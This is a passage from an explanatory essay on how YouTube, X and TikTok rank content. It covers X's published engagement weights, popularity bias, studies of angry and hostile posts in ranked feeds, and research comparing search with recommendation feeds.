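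A YouTube help page for creators divides the signals into those about the viewer's tastes and those about how well a video performs when YouTube offers it to people, such as whether they click and watch. This kind of performance is a rate, so it can be high even when a video has few views. If YouTube shows a football clip 50 million times and it gets a million views, its click rate is 2%. A pruning video shown 3,000 times that gets 300 views has a click rate of 10%.

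YouTube benefits from presenting its ranking as a service to viewers, so its descriptions need some support from elsewhere. For watch time, that support comes from a 2016 paper by Google's engineers, which described the training method in enough detail for other engineers to copy. The evidence for the shift to satisfaction depends much more on the company's own statements. Bergen and Shaw noted that YouTube declined to share details of how it used its metrics to rank videos.

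The public view count became an even weaker guide in 2025. Since 31 March 2025, YouTube has counted a view of a Short, its format for brief vertical videos, each time the Short starts to play or replays, with no minimum viewing time. It kept the older, stricter measure, now called "engaged views", and still used it to decide what creators earn. Public counts could therefore rise overnight without anyone watching more, and a million views of a Short no longer means the same as a million views of a longer video.

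In July 2025, YouTube also announced that it was replacing its Trending page, launched in 2015, with separate charts for categories such as music. Trending was the part of YouTube that best fitted the view-count theory. It showed everyone in a country the same list, based on factors including total views, how fast views were growing and where they came from.

### Three videos and three orders

Changing the goal a feed is optimized for can reverse its order, even if the videos and viewers stay the same. Suppose a service shows each of three videos 1,000 times. Video A has a misleading title, video B is a careful tutorial, and video C is absorbing and full of outrage.

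| Video | Views | Minutes watched | Satisfied viewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: misleading title | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| B: careful tutorial | 40 | 320 | 30 |
| C: absorbing outrage | 80 | 720 | 20 |

Ranking by views puts A first, then C, then B, though people who click on A leave after an average of one minute. Ranking by watch time puts C first and A last, because viewers of C stay for nine minutes on average. Ranking by the number of satisfied viewers puts B, the tutorial, first. Only 40 people open it, but three-quarters of them are glad they did, compared with a quarter of those who open C.

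Putting C at the top of the feed instead of A reduces views from 100 to 80 and raises watch time from 100 minutes to 720. YouTube also reported a fall in views and a rise in watch time in 2012.

Real services combine several aims, so the ranking depends on how much weight each aim gets. Suppose the score is the number of minutes watched plus w points for each satisfied viewer. The tutorial scores 320 + 30w and the outrage video scores 720 + 20w, so the tutorial ranks higher only if a satisfied viewer counts for more than 40 minutes of watching. A service that says it considers satisfaction could still put the outrage video first if it uses a smaller weight.

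YouTube's "valued watchtime" counts only the time that viewers rate highly. If satisfied viewers watch as long as everyone else, B has 30 × 8 = 240 valued minutes and C has 20 × 9 = 180, so the tutorial now wins, but not by much. C would win again if its satisfied viewers stayed for more than 12 minutes each.

A feed that ranks by watch time would put C first and A last, even though A has the most views. Someone who sees C at the top might think it is there because it is popular, since it has twice as many views as B. People rarely scroll far enough to see what a feed has placed last, so they are likely to miss cases like A that would correct them.

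### What X has published

X has published more of its ranking system than any other large social network. In March 2023, when X was still called Twitter, its owner Elon Musk promised in a post that open code would let any interested person determine "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) reproduces the post.

The model Twitter described in 2023 used several thousand features of the user, the author, the post and past engagement, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026). For each post, it predicted how likely the user was to reply, retweet, like, watch the video or react negatively. Popularity could have been one of the features. Video viewing hardly mattered in the final score. Twitter's documentation gave a weight of 0.5 to the chance of a like and only 0.005 to the chance that the user would watch at least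 half of a video.

X released a rebuilt system in January 2026 and has since updated the published code. X's May description (X, 2026) lists "P(video_view)" among the model's predictions. This is the probability that a particular user will view the video. The number of other people who have viewed it affects this prediction only to the extent that their behaviour helped train the model.

The release of August 2026 added the working weights. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like"), listed them for the Russian site SecurityLab:

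| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Share by copying the link | 20 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Open a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Mark "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Report the post | −234 |

If the model predicts a 100% chance that a user will open a video, this adds only 0.05 to the score, the same amount as a 10% chance of a like.

Many people who read the formula at first thought its weights were multiplied by counts of other users' reactions. Because 234 is 468 times 0.5, some began posting that a single report would cancel out 468 likes. The next day X's developers added a note explaining that the system multiplies each weight by the probability that one viewer will react that way, not by the number of likes or reports a post has received. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to have any effect.

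Other parts of the code also work against a ranking by accumulated views. The system drops posts more than 48 hours old, so a large view total from last month can't keep a post in the feed. It also boosts some posts by little-known authors that have had few showings, moving them up to around the 15th or 16th position. The settings for this boost include limits of 1,000 showings and 1,000 followers and a maximum age of 24 hours, although some of them vary between experimental groups. X counts a view when it shows a post to someone, so this boost goes to posts because their view counts are low.

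Popularity could still affect the ranking. In May, X described a step that fetches a post's "engagement counts" but did not explain what the system does with them. A trained model can also reflect popularity without receiving a count. If many people like an author's posts, X's model may learn to represent those posts with lists of numbers that lead it to predict likes from nearly anyone.

Outsiders can't easily check how strongly X's system favours posts that are already popular. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that the code X had released earlier in 2026 was "redacted" and could not support real auditing (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026). The August release addressed part of this criticism by including the weights and the code for training the model. But the data X supplied for experiments is synthetic,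 so nobody outside the company can use it to measure how much the real system favours popular posts.

The weights also go out of date. X cut the weight for replies from 13.5 to 5 between the 2023 and 2026 versions. In October 2026, Musk announced two more changes, which Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* described as a move away from relying mainly on likes, reposts and replies. The form of the calculation stayed the same between the 2023 and 2026 versions. Both added up predictions about the individual user, and neither included total views in the sum.

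### What TikTok has said

TikTok has published descriptions of its recommendation system but no comparable code. Its *Introduction to the TikTok recommendation system* describes a similar score, which estimates how likely a user is to interact with each video. An older explanation from TikTok (2023) lists finishing a longer video as a strong sign of interest and being in the same country as the creator as a weak one.

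On the older page, TikTok also denies that either an account's number of followers or its earlier hits are "direct factors". This rules out the version of the view-count theory in which a creator's past success leads to a higher place, but the video's own views could still play a role. Followers and earlier hits could also matter indirectly, and TikTok acknowledges on the same page that an account with more followers is likely to get more views because it has a larger audience.

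### How view counts can matter indirectly

A service that doesn't use view counts in its ranking may still show them under every video, where they can affect what people click on. The sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested this kind of influence in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They set up a website where 14,341 people, most of them recruited through a site popular with teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked.

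The researchers randomly assigned each visitor to an independent or a social condition. In the independent condition, visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. In the social condition, they also saw how many times earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers split the social condition into eight "worlds", each with its own counts starting from zero, so they could compare how the same songs did in each one.

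Seeing the counts made popular songs more popular and unpopular songs less so, and made success harder to predict. One song, "Lockdown" by the band 52metro, ranked 26th of 48 in the independent condition but came first in one world and 40th in another. Quality still had some influence, since the best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well.

The researchers ran the experiment twice with different layouts. In the first run, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, so the visible download counts alone must have caused the difference. In the second, the site listed the songs in one column with the most downloaded at the top, much like a feed that ranks by view count. Both the inequality and the unpredictability increased, so sorting by the counts added to the effect of showing them.

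The effect is probably weaker on YouTube. The visitors knew nothing about the bands and had little information besides the counts, while a gardener choosing a pruning video can also see the title, thumbnail and channel name. But the ranking model learns from any extra clicks that a high view count attracts, so it may predict more clicks for that video even if its designers never gave it the view count.

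Popular items also benefit because recommenders have more data about them. Researchers use "popularity bias" to mean a recommender's tendency to show popular items more than users' tastes would justify. Suppose YouTube has shown a pruning video to 20 suitable viewers, two of whom clicked, and a football clip to 20,000 suitable viewers, 2,000 of whom clicked. Both have a click rate of 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9.6% to 10.4% for the football clip and from about 1% to 32% for the pruning video.

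A common way to handle such uncertainty is to pull estimates based on little data towards the average. If the average click rate is 2%, a system might treat every video as if it had 100 extra showings and two extra clicks. The estimate for the pruning video becomes (2 + 2)/(20 + 100), or 3.3%, while the football clip stays very close to 10%. The system therefore ranks the football clip far higher, although both videos have the same observed click rate. This is reasonable, since most videos with two clicks from 20 showings were probably just lucky. But a good video that ranks low gets few showings, so its estimate is slow to rise.

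Popularity bias also comes from basing recommendations on what other people watch. In its 2021 post, YouTube gives the example of recommending jazz to a tennis fan because other people who like the same tennis videos also enjoy jazz. Suppose 30% of all viewers have watched a hit song and 1% have watched a jazz lesson, while of 10,000 tennis fans, 3,000 have watched the song and 500 have watched the lesson. Tennis fans are then no more likely than viewers overall to have watched the song, but five times as likely to have watched the lesson. A system that uses the tennis fans' totals without adjusting for overall popularity will recommend the song, and it will do the same for nearly everyone else.

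Services have ways of limiting the bias. X boosts little-known authors, and YouTube's 2016 system corrected for a video's age. Goodrow acknowledged the underlying problem in the WNYC interview, when the presenter asked what would happen to a wonderful hamster video posted without any tags. Goodrow said YouTube was trying to keep such videos from being overlooked, but it learned what a video was about, and how popular it might be, partly from people watching it alongside other videos.

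Personalisation limits how much popularity can increase an item's reach. The football clip's 2,000 clicks came from people the system had already picked as likely to enjoy football, so they are little help in predicting whether a gardener who has never watched a match would enjoy the clip. A pruning video popular among gardeners has a better chance of reaching that gardener, even with a thousandth of the football clip's views.

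## Does ranking by engagement favour sensational content?

Publications by YouTube, X and TikTok suggest that they rank items by predicted responses, not by view count. Feeds could still oversupply sensational content, as step 3 of the view-count theory claims, if people respond more strongly to it and the ranking therefore shows it more often. Step 2, which says that items with many views are disproportionately sensational, depends mainly on how people respond.

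### Sensational content and its neighbours

Sensational content often overlaps with four other kinds of content, but each kind can occur without the rest.

| Kind | What defines it | An example that is only this |
|---|---|---|
| Sensational | It provokes more feeling or curiosity than its substance warrants | An accurately titled video that replays a harmless falling branch to ominous music |
| Clickbait | Its title or thumbnail withholds or misstates what is inside, to get a click | "Clean this tool before you prune", on a calm and correct video about shears |
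| Divisive | It sets social groups against each other | A measured post, with correct figures, that blames second-home owners for a shortage of allotments |
| Extreme | Its position is far from the political mainstream | A dry lecture on the economics of abolishing private land |
| False | It makes untrue claims | A dull video that gives the wrong month for pruning apple trees |

Clickbait is the closest thing to sensational content, because a teasing title often raises more curiosity than the item deserves. Ranking by watch time works against clickbait that people soon leave, as in the earlier example of three videos, but not against sensational videos that they watch to the end.

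Sensational content is hard to measure because someone has to judge whether a post's tone is stronger than its subject warrants. In a furious post about a real injustice, for example, the anger may be justified. Researchers mostly measure things that are easier to identify, such as negative words, anger, or hostility towards political opponents, so their results are only indirect evidence about sensational content.

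### Strong feeling attracts clicks

Upworthy, a website founded in 2012 that became famous for clickbait, left an unusually good record of what people click on. Its editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story. The site showed the most promising ones to randomly chosen visitors and counted the clicks. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed 12,448 of these tests, covering 53,699 headlines shown a total of 205 million times. Every headline in a test led to the same story, so the story can't explain the differences in clicks.

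In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each additional positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes. The average click rate was 1.39%, so one more negative word would raise it to about 1.42%, or 32 more clicks per 100,000 showings.

That is a small effect, and the most common negative words were "wrong", "bad" and "awful", which are not very sensational. Click rates could differ far more between whole headlines. In one test, a headline that asked readers to imagine being raped at work and silenced by their boss had a click rate of 0.92%, compared with 0.21% for a headline on the same story that asked people who support the troops to give up 12 minutes. But the second headline also gave little idea of what the story was about, so shock may explain only part of the gap.

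Hostility seems to make a bigger difference to sharing. *Hostility towards outsiders motivates engagement on social media* (Hedrih, 2025) describes a study of nearly 3 million Facebook and Twitter posts by news organisations and members of the US Congress. People shared posts about the opposing political group about twice as often as posts about their own. The study wasn't an experiment, and accounts that attack their opponents may attract followers who share more of everything.

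Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, compared each user's posts with one another, using more than 10 million posts from seven platforms. Users got more engagement when they linked to lower-quality news sites than when they linked to better ones. One of the platforms, Mastodon, lists the newest posts first in its home feed, so this pattern probably doesn't depend on ranking. However, a news site can be low-quality because it is careless rather than sensational.

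A small preference can have a large effect if a feed keeps acting on it. Suppose 10% of a site's headlines are sensational and contain five more negative words than the others. At Upworthy's rate, the sensational headlines would get 12% more clicks per showing (1.023⁵ ≈ 1.12). If the site shows every headline equally often, they get 11.1% of the clicks, barely more than their 10% share of headlines. But if the site sets each round's showings in proportion to the previous round's clicks, they take up about 26% of showings after ten rounds. Real feeds make separate predictions for each user and limit repetition, so they won't follow this calculation exactly.

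For step 2, this evidence supports only a tendency. None of these studies checked how many of the most-viewed items were sensational.

### What Twitter's ranking added

Measuring the effect of ranking requires a comparison with what the same person would have seen without it. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for 806 American Twitter users, whom they recruited through an online survey site in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed while covering the screen so that the person couldn't read them yet. At the same time, the researchers downloaded the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed.

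Participants then rated both sets of tweets, shuffled together. They judged how angry, sad, anxious or happy each tweet's author was, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. For political tweets, they also rated how far left or right the tweet leaned, whether it was hostile towards a political group, and whether it made them feel better or worse about each side. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which made it harder to pick out only the striking results from the 26 outcomes they tested.

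The main differences, in standard deviations, were these:

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with newest tweets |
|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political group | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 |
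| Reader's wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The standard deviation here measures how much anger varied among tweets in the newest-first feed. If anger followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would mean the average tweet in the ranked feed was angrier than about 68% of those in the newest-first feed.

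The ranked feed made participants feel more of all four emotions. Milli and colleagues had expected it to make them happier and less angry, since Twitter wants its users to come back. Participants may have read too much anger into tweets they disagreed with, so the researchers also had GPT-4, a language model, rate the text, and got similar results.

To find out whether people still preferred the angrier tweets, the researchers built a third feed from the same 20 or so tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant had said they wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent, and −1 if they didn't want to. The feed showed the ten highest-scoring tweets, with ties broken at random. It had more happiness and less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's ranked feed.

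However, most of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, and fewer tweets came from political opponents. The researchers then tried breaking ties in favour of non-hostile tweets. This greatly reduced hostile content without filling the feed with tweets from the reader's own side.

The study covers only the top of the feed at one moment, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The third feed also drew on a small pool of tweets, about half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement. A larger pool might have included civil posts by people's opponents that they wanted to read.

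### Hostile posts on X since then

A later audit of X, *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern. The audit ran 1,120 accounts for 24 days, starting on US election day in November 2024. A language model controlled each account, following a description of an invented person's age, background and politics. For every post, the model chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or move on. Each account browsed both X's ranked For You feed and its newest-first Following feed.

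Posts that an automated classifier rated as abusive or harmful ("toxic") were 39.2% more common in For You than in Following. If 5% of posts in Following were toxic, for example, about 7% of those in For You would be. Polarising posts, which blame or attack one group in a moral conflict with another, were also more common in For You. However, the weeks after an election are unusually heated, and the researchers had told the model to respond to at least one post in five, which may be more often than many people do.

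One possible reason for the pattern is that X treats an argument as a sign of interest. In a study published in 2026, researchers collected both feeds from 715 American X users, surveyed them about their values, and found that the For You feed favoured posts that conflicted with those values. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), X also served more ragebait (content meant to anger people) to self-identified Democrats. According to Petrova's *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (2026), the researchers suspect that people reply to posts they dislike and that X then shows them more of the same. In the weights that X released in August 2026, a predicted reply, even an angry one, counts ten times as much as a predicted like.

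The accounts in Morosini and colleagues' audit never replied to anything, but For You still showed them more toxic posts, so a user's own arguments can't be the only cause. X's model also learns from other people's behaviour, so it may predict that a new user will respond to a post that has made many others angry.

X may have reduced the problem since the values study came out. Its former head of product, Nikita Bier, said that X had cut ragebait recommendations about tenfold, according to IT之家's *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容，以提高用户互动率* (2026) ("Stanford study: X's algorithm prioritises content that incites anger, to raise user engagement"). That figure comes from an insider rather than an outside audit.

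*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which a browser extension, rather than X itself, changed the order of posts. During the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 American X users installed the extension. A language model checked political posts for eight signs of antidemocratic attitudes or hostility between the parties, such as opposition to any cooperation with the other side. The extension treated a post as hostile if it showed at least four.

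The extension left everyone's feed unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved hostile posts down for some participants and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their usual order. Hostile posts had made up 10.6% of what participants saw, and moving them down cut this exposure by 91%. This made participants' feelings towards the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), while adding hostile posts made feelings 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise. Moving hostile posts down also reduced anger and sadness while people were scrolling, but the researchers found no significant effect on emotions after the experiment.

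This experiment shows that the order of posts affects readers, but it doesn't show that X favours hostile posts. In a 2024 preprint, Piccardi and colleagues reported that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. About a third of the political posts were hostile, so a feed that favoured political posts in general would also show more hostility. That can't fully explain the Twitter audit, though, because political tweets in the ranked feed were angrier than those in the newest-first feed.

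Ranking may also affect what people write. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people learn from ranked feeds which messages spread, and that this gradually changes what is available to everyone. If this is right, even a newest-first feed contains posts written to do well in the ranking, so comparing it with a ranked feed understates the effect of ranking. Social Media Today reports that Harvard researchers found a sharp rise in anger on Twitter and X between 2013 and 2025, including in posts by policymakers. This fits Clementson's argument, but politics may also have become angrier for other reasons.

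### YouTube shows a different pattern

Early audits of YouTube found that following one recommendation after another led to more extreme videos, according to *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026). But such an audit can't show whether a real viewer would have watched something milder without the recommendations. People also reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links on other sites.

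In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) separated the two influences with automated accounts that copied real people. They took the viewing histories of 125 Americans from a panel that tracked desktop browsing, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each person, four accounts watched the same 60 videos from that person's history, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One account then watched the next 60 videos in the history, while the other three followed recommendations. Of those three, one always took the top video in the sidebar, another picked at random from the sidebar, and the last picked at random from the homepage.

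The researchers compared the partisanship of the videos each real person watched with that of the videos watched by accounts that followed YouTube's recommendations. On average, people chose more partisan videos than YouTube recommended, for all three ways of following recommendations. The difference was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos and small for people who mainly watched centrist news. When accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos, far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but lingered on the homepage.

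The researchers repeated the comparison with a popularity score based on views, likes and comments, and found no consistent effect. This is evidence against step 1 of the view-count theory on YouTube, because a feed that strongly favoured popular videos should have led these accounts to videos that were more popular than the ones the real people watched.

However, the study measured partisanship rather than sensationalism, and a calm video can be partisan. It also scored whole channels, so it would miss a channel's occasional outrageous video. YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019 to reduce harmful content, and the researchers ran the experiment in early 2023, so the results don't contradict complaints about earlier years.

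The Twitter and YouTube studies also used different baselines. Milli and colleagues compared a ranked feed with posts from accounts people chose to follow. Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared recommendations with the videos people watched, some of which they may have found through recommendations. A feed can contain angrier content than someone's subscriptions and still be milder than what that person clicks on.

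YouTube's recommendations may lead people away from news. Huang and Yang (2024), in *Auditing Entertainment Traps on YouTube*, analysed 1.7 million pairs of videos from 2019, each a video and its first "Up Next" recommendation. The data came from logged-out visits, to keep personal viewing history from affecting the results. The recommendation was an entertainment video after 18% of news videos, but a news video after only 3% of entertainment videos.

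To see where this would lead, the researchers used a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next step depends only on the current one. Suppose YouTube had only news and entertainment, and everyone always accepted the recommendation. The mix would settle once equal numbers of people were moving in each direction:

share watching news × 0.18 = share watching entertainment × 0.03

Entertainment would then have six times as many viewers as news. When the model included all of YouTube's categories, 16.3% of recommendations went to entertainment and 5.1% to news, a ratio of about three to one.

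Entertainment isn't necessarily sensational, and news can be. The ratio also doesn't show how much YouTube favours entertainment, because even random recommendations would lead to entertainment more often if the site had more of it.

*Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) simulated a viewer following recommendations, starting from videos about the South China Sea dispute and Taiwan's 2024 election. The recommendations quickly moved to entertainment and other non-political subjects. Their tone also shifted from neutral or angry to joyful or neutral, according to Tubefilter's *Research shows that YouTube Shorts steers from viewers away from political content*. If engagement ranking always favoured anger, the tone should have become angrier. Ranking by engagement favours whatever keeps a particular audience responding, which may be arguments on X and cheerful clips on Shorts.

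### Clicking on something and wanting it

People often click on things they wouldn't choose if they stopped to think. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a service that wants to make its users better off but can observe only their engagement. The users in the model have inconsistent preferences, so what they do in the moment can differ from what they want.

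A simplified version with invented numbers shows the difficulty. A gardener opens an app to watch one useful video, which is worth 10 points to her on reflection. After each video, she has a probability p of watching another on impulse, so she watches p/(1 − p) extra videos on average. Each extra video subtracts one point because it wastes her time.

| Chance of watching another | Videos per visit | Value of the visit to her |
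|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 9 |
| 80% | 5 | 6 |
| 90% | 10 | 1 |
| 92% | 12.5 | −1.5 |

As the feed becomes harder to leave, viewing rises and the value of each visit falls. At 92%, the visits do the user more harm than good, so if she thinks it over, she deletes the app. Her engagement with the service therefore grows steadily and then suddenly drops to zero. The paper's model produces the same pattern, with users quitting "cold turkey".

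More engagement can also be a good sign. If each extra video added one point to the value of the gardener's visit instead of subtracting one, raising the chance from 50% to 90% would increase that value from 11 points to 19. The service would see the same rise from two videos to ten in both cases, so it needs other evidence to tell them apart. This is one reason to survey viewers about their satisfaction, as YouTube does.

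The political tweets in Milli and colleagues' audit are a real example of this gap. Twitter's own tests had shown that ranking made people spend more time on the service, but participants in the audit wanted the political tweets selected by ranking less than those in the newest-first feed. *Why Twitter Sometimes Rewards What Most People Disapprove of* found a similar mismatch in 6,135 tweets by US senators. Tweets that dismissed opponents got more likes and retweets than tweets that engaged with them constructively, but a survey of 856 people found that the public, if anything, preferred the constructive ones. The people who liked the tweets weren't necessarily those surveyed, so the mismatch may reflect a vocal minority rather than people engaging with tweets they disapprove of.

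What people say they want is also imperfect evidence. They may give the answer that sounds respectable, and in the Twitter audit, ranking tweets by users' stated preferences still left many that attacked the other side.

### Where the claim holds

The best evidence that feeds oversupply sensational content comes from X, formerly Twitter. Anger alone doesn't make a post sensational, but Twitter's ranked feed selected angrier political tweets that readers wanted less, which suggests that much of the extra anger was unwanted. That evidence is from 2023, and the late 2024 audit measured toxic and polarising posts without asking real people whether they wanted them.

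Evidence since 2019 suggests that YouTube's recommendations pull viewers away from established news, but it doesn't support a general pull towards extreme or angry videos. During the 2022 French presidential campaign, recommendations in YouTube's news section shifted from traditional news organisations towards channels made for YouTube, according to *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026). Such channels may be sober or sensational. None of these studies covers subjects like gardening, where a feed could favour spectacular accidents over useful lessons without any change in its politics.

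Much of the research on TikTok is about political leaning, including the study described in *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds* (Dolan, 2026). However, a feed can favour one party without favouring sensational videos. Research cited in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* found that sources of misinformation on Facebook get disproportionate engagement for their number of followers. This shows how people respond to false content, but it doesn't show how much of that content the ranking adds.

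Even on X, people who believe the view-count theory reach a partly correct conclusion for the wrong reason. A post with 300 views can rank high in a user's feed if X's model predicts that the user will argue with it. Someone who believes the theory would worry less about that post than about one with a million views.

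## Searching instead of scrolling

Someone who searches decides what to look for, but the service still ranks the results. Step 4 of the view-count theory, that searching avoids the feed's selection, is therefore at best half right. How much the service shapes what people find depends on the query, the subject and, increasingly, whether it answers with a list or with its own text.

### Who sets the goal

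Manual search means finding content by typing a query instead of choosing from a feed. A gardener who types "prune apple tree" into YouTube has decided what she wants before the site shows her anything. On the homepage, she looks through the videos YouTube has picked to find something to watch.

Suggested queries blur the line between search and recommendation. If she types "prune ap" and accepts "prune apple tree", the service has saved her some typing and the goal is still hers. If she opens the search page with nothing in mind and taps the first suggestion, she is following a recommendation in the form of a query. Between these cases are suggestions that divert people from what they were looking for. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) reported that Bing, Microsoft's search engine, completed "subway" with words such as "menu", "coupons" and "surfers", which don't help someone who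 wants a train. The suggestions came from earlier searches, and Bing was more likely to suggest phrases that people had used more often. These suggestions are closer to a popularity ranking than most feeds are.

A results page can also contain videos that don't answer the query. These are best treated as a small feed of recommendations alongside the search results. The gardener is searching when she opens a pruning video, but if she opens the prank video below it, she is following a recommendation.

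AI-written answers are harder to classify. The gardener still sets the goal, so by this definition she is searching. But a list of results would let her choose which sources to believe, while a written answer has already selected and combined several pages. That makes it much less useful to people who search in order to pick their own sources. The law may also treat such answers differently from links. A German court has held Google liable for false ones (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*).

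### Search and the feeling of control

Lukoff, Lyngs and colleagues (2021), in *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency*, asked 120 American users of YouTube's mobile app which three things about it made them feel most in control of their time, and which three made them feel least in control. Each had spent at least three hours on YouTube in the previous week. After discarding vague answers and those about willpower or the phone itself, the researchers had 467 mentions of specific features.

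| Feature | Mentions | Share saying it reduced control |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 128 | 77% |
| Autoplay | 32 | 87% |
| Search | 36 | 33% |
| Subscriptions | 35 | 0% |
| Playlists | 39 | 0% |

These percentages are shares of mentions, not of users. The 33% for search is 12 mentions out of 36, and people who had no strong feelings about search didn't bring it up. The gap between search and recommendations is still too wide to attribute to chance.

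People who complained about search mostly said it didn't do what they asked. One used specific terms but still had to scan past "vaguely or even unrelated stuff". People mentioned irrelevant recommendations 42 times, always as something that reduced their control. Opinion on relevant recommendations was split almost evenly, because a well-chosen video can be welcome or can keep someone up until two in the morning. Better predictions would fix the irrelevant recommendations but might make it harder for people to stop watching.

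These answers are about feeling in control, which isn't the same as finding good information.

### A version of YouTube that starts with search

The same research group then built an Android app that plays YouTube videos. In a field experiment reported in *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Lyngs and colleagues, 2023), 46 Americans used three versions of the app for a week each. The researchers recruited them from a survey of 606 YouTube users, choosing only people who were trying to change how they used YouTube or planned to start trying within a month.

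The Explore version opened on an endless page of recommendations, showed related videos under the one playing and started the next one automatically. The Focus version opened on a search bar. It had no related videos or autoplay, and it hid recommendations unless the user turned on a category. The Switch version had a button for moving between the two. Participants had to use each version on at least three days, for at least 30 minutes in total. When they left the app, it showed a prompt to rate that session from 1 to 7, at most once an hour.

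| Median for one week | Explore (recommendations first) | Focus (search first) | Switch (toggle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes in the app | 117 | 145 | 107 |
| Videos started | 16.5 | 11 | 11 |
| Minutes per video | 6.6 | 10.6 | 9.1 |
| Searches | 5.5 | 10 | 4.5 |
| Feeling of control | 4.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Fit with personal goals | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5.3 |

People rated the search-first version (Focus) above the recommendations-first version (Explore) on all three questions. They also spent more time in Focus, which the researchers hadn't expected. They started fewer videos there but watched each one for longer. One participant went from a 15-minute yoga video to another yoga video in Focus, but from a relaxation video to a celebrity cooking challenge to a hip-hop hit in Explore.

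The paper gives a p-value of 0.14 for the difference in control between Explore and Focus, which is almost certainly a misprint for 0.014. A p-value of 0.14 would mean the difference could easily be chance, but the paper calls it statistically significant. The test statistic is 2.71, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.007, or about 0.013 after the paper's correction for making several comparisons. The two other comparisons of Explore and Focus have similar test statistics, 2.66 and 2.74, and p-values of 0.016 and 0.012.

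A more serious limitation is that the recommendations weren't personalised. YouTube doesn't give outside developers access to people's viewing histories, so the Explore homepage showed everyone the most popular videos in the United States in categories such as music and comedy. This is close to the feed that the view-count theory describes, so the experiment suggests that many people would be better off searching if feeds did work that way. It is weaker evidence about current feeds, which would have shown the yoga enthusiast more yoga. Lukoff and colleagues expected that personalised recommendations would have been more tempting as well as more relevant, perhaps raising satisfaction while fitting people's goals less well.

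In the Explore version, the researchers also added the word "viral" to every search query to make the results distracting. One participant looking for Spanish-language music videos couldn't find them there and felt limited to "what somebody else chose for me". Because Explore and Focus differed in their homepages, related videos, autoplay and search results, the experiment can't show how much each difference mattered. The longer time participants spent in Focus also doesn't mean that search makes people watch more. Participants had said they spent a median of 87 minutes a day in YouTube's own app, and they could go back to it whenever Explore disappointed them. The researchers didn't measure whether they did.

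The toggle version scored highest on every rating, but its lead over Focus was statistically significant only for satisfaction. Everyone also used it last, because the researchers wanted people to know both modes before switching between them. By the third week, participants were more practised with the app, and those who disliked it most may have dropped out.

### How far a query limits the ranking

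Search results are ranked lists, and the ranking resembles a feed's. Golebiewski and boyd, who worked at Microsoft, describe search engines as estimating how likely each page is to lead to a good outcome for the user, given the query. The engines base this estimate on the words on the page, the text of links to it, the user's location, and what other people searched for and clicked on. In the notation used earlier for feeds, P(a | u, i) becomes P(a | u, i, q), where q is the query. In 2012, YouTube made watch time the goal for ranking both search results and suggested videos.

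Adding q changes the results a lot when the query is specific. The video of a man felling a tree onto his own car might do well in the gardener's feed, but it is unlikely to rank high for "prune apple tree spur-bearing varieties". A vague query narrows the results little more than no query would. The same video matches "tree cutting" well, and may come first if viewers love it.

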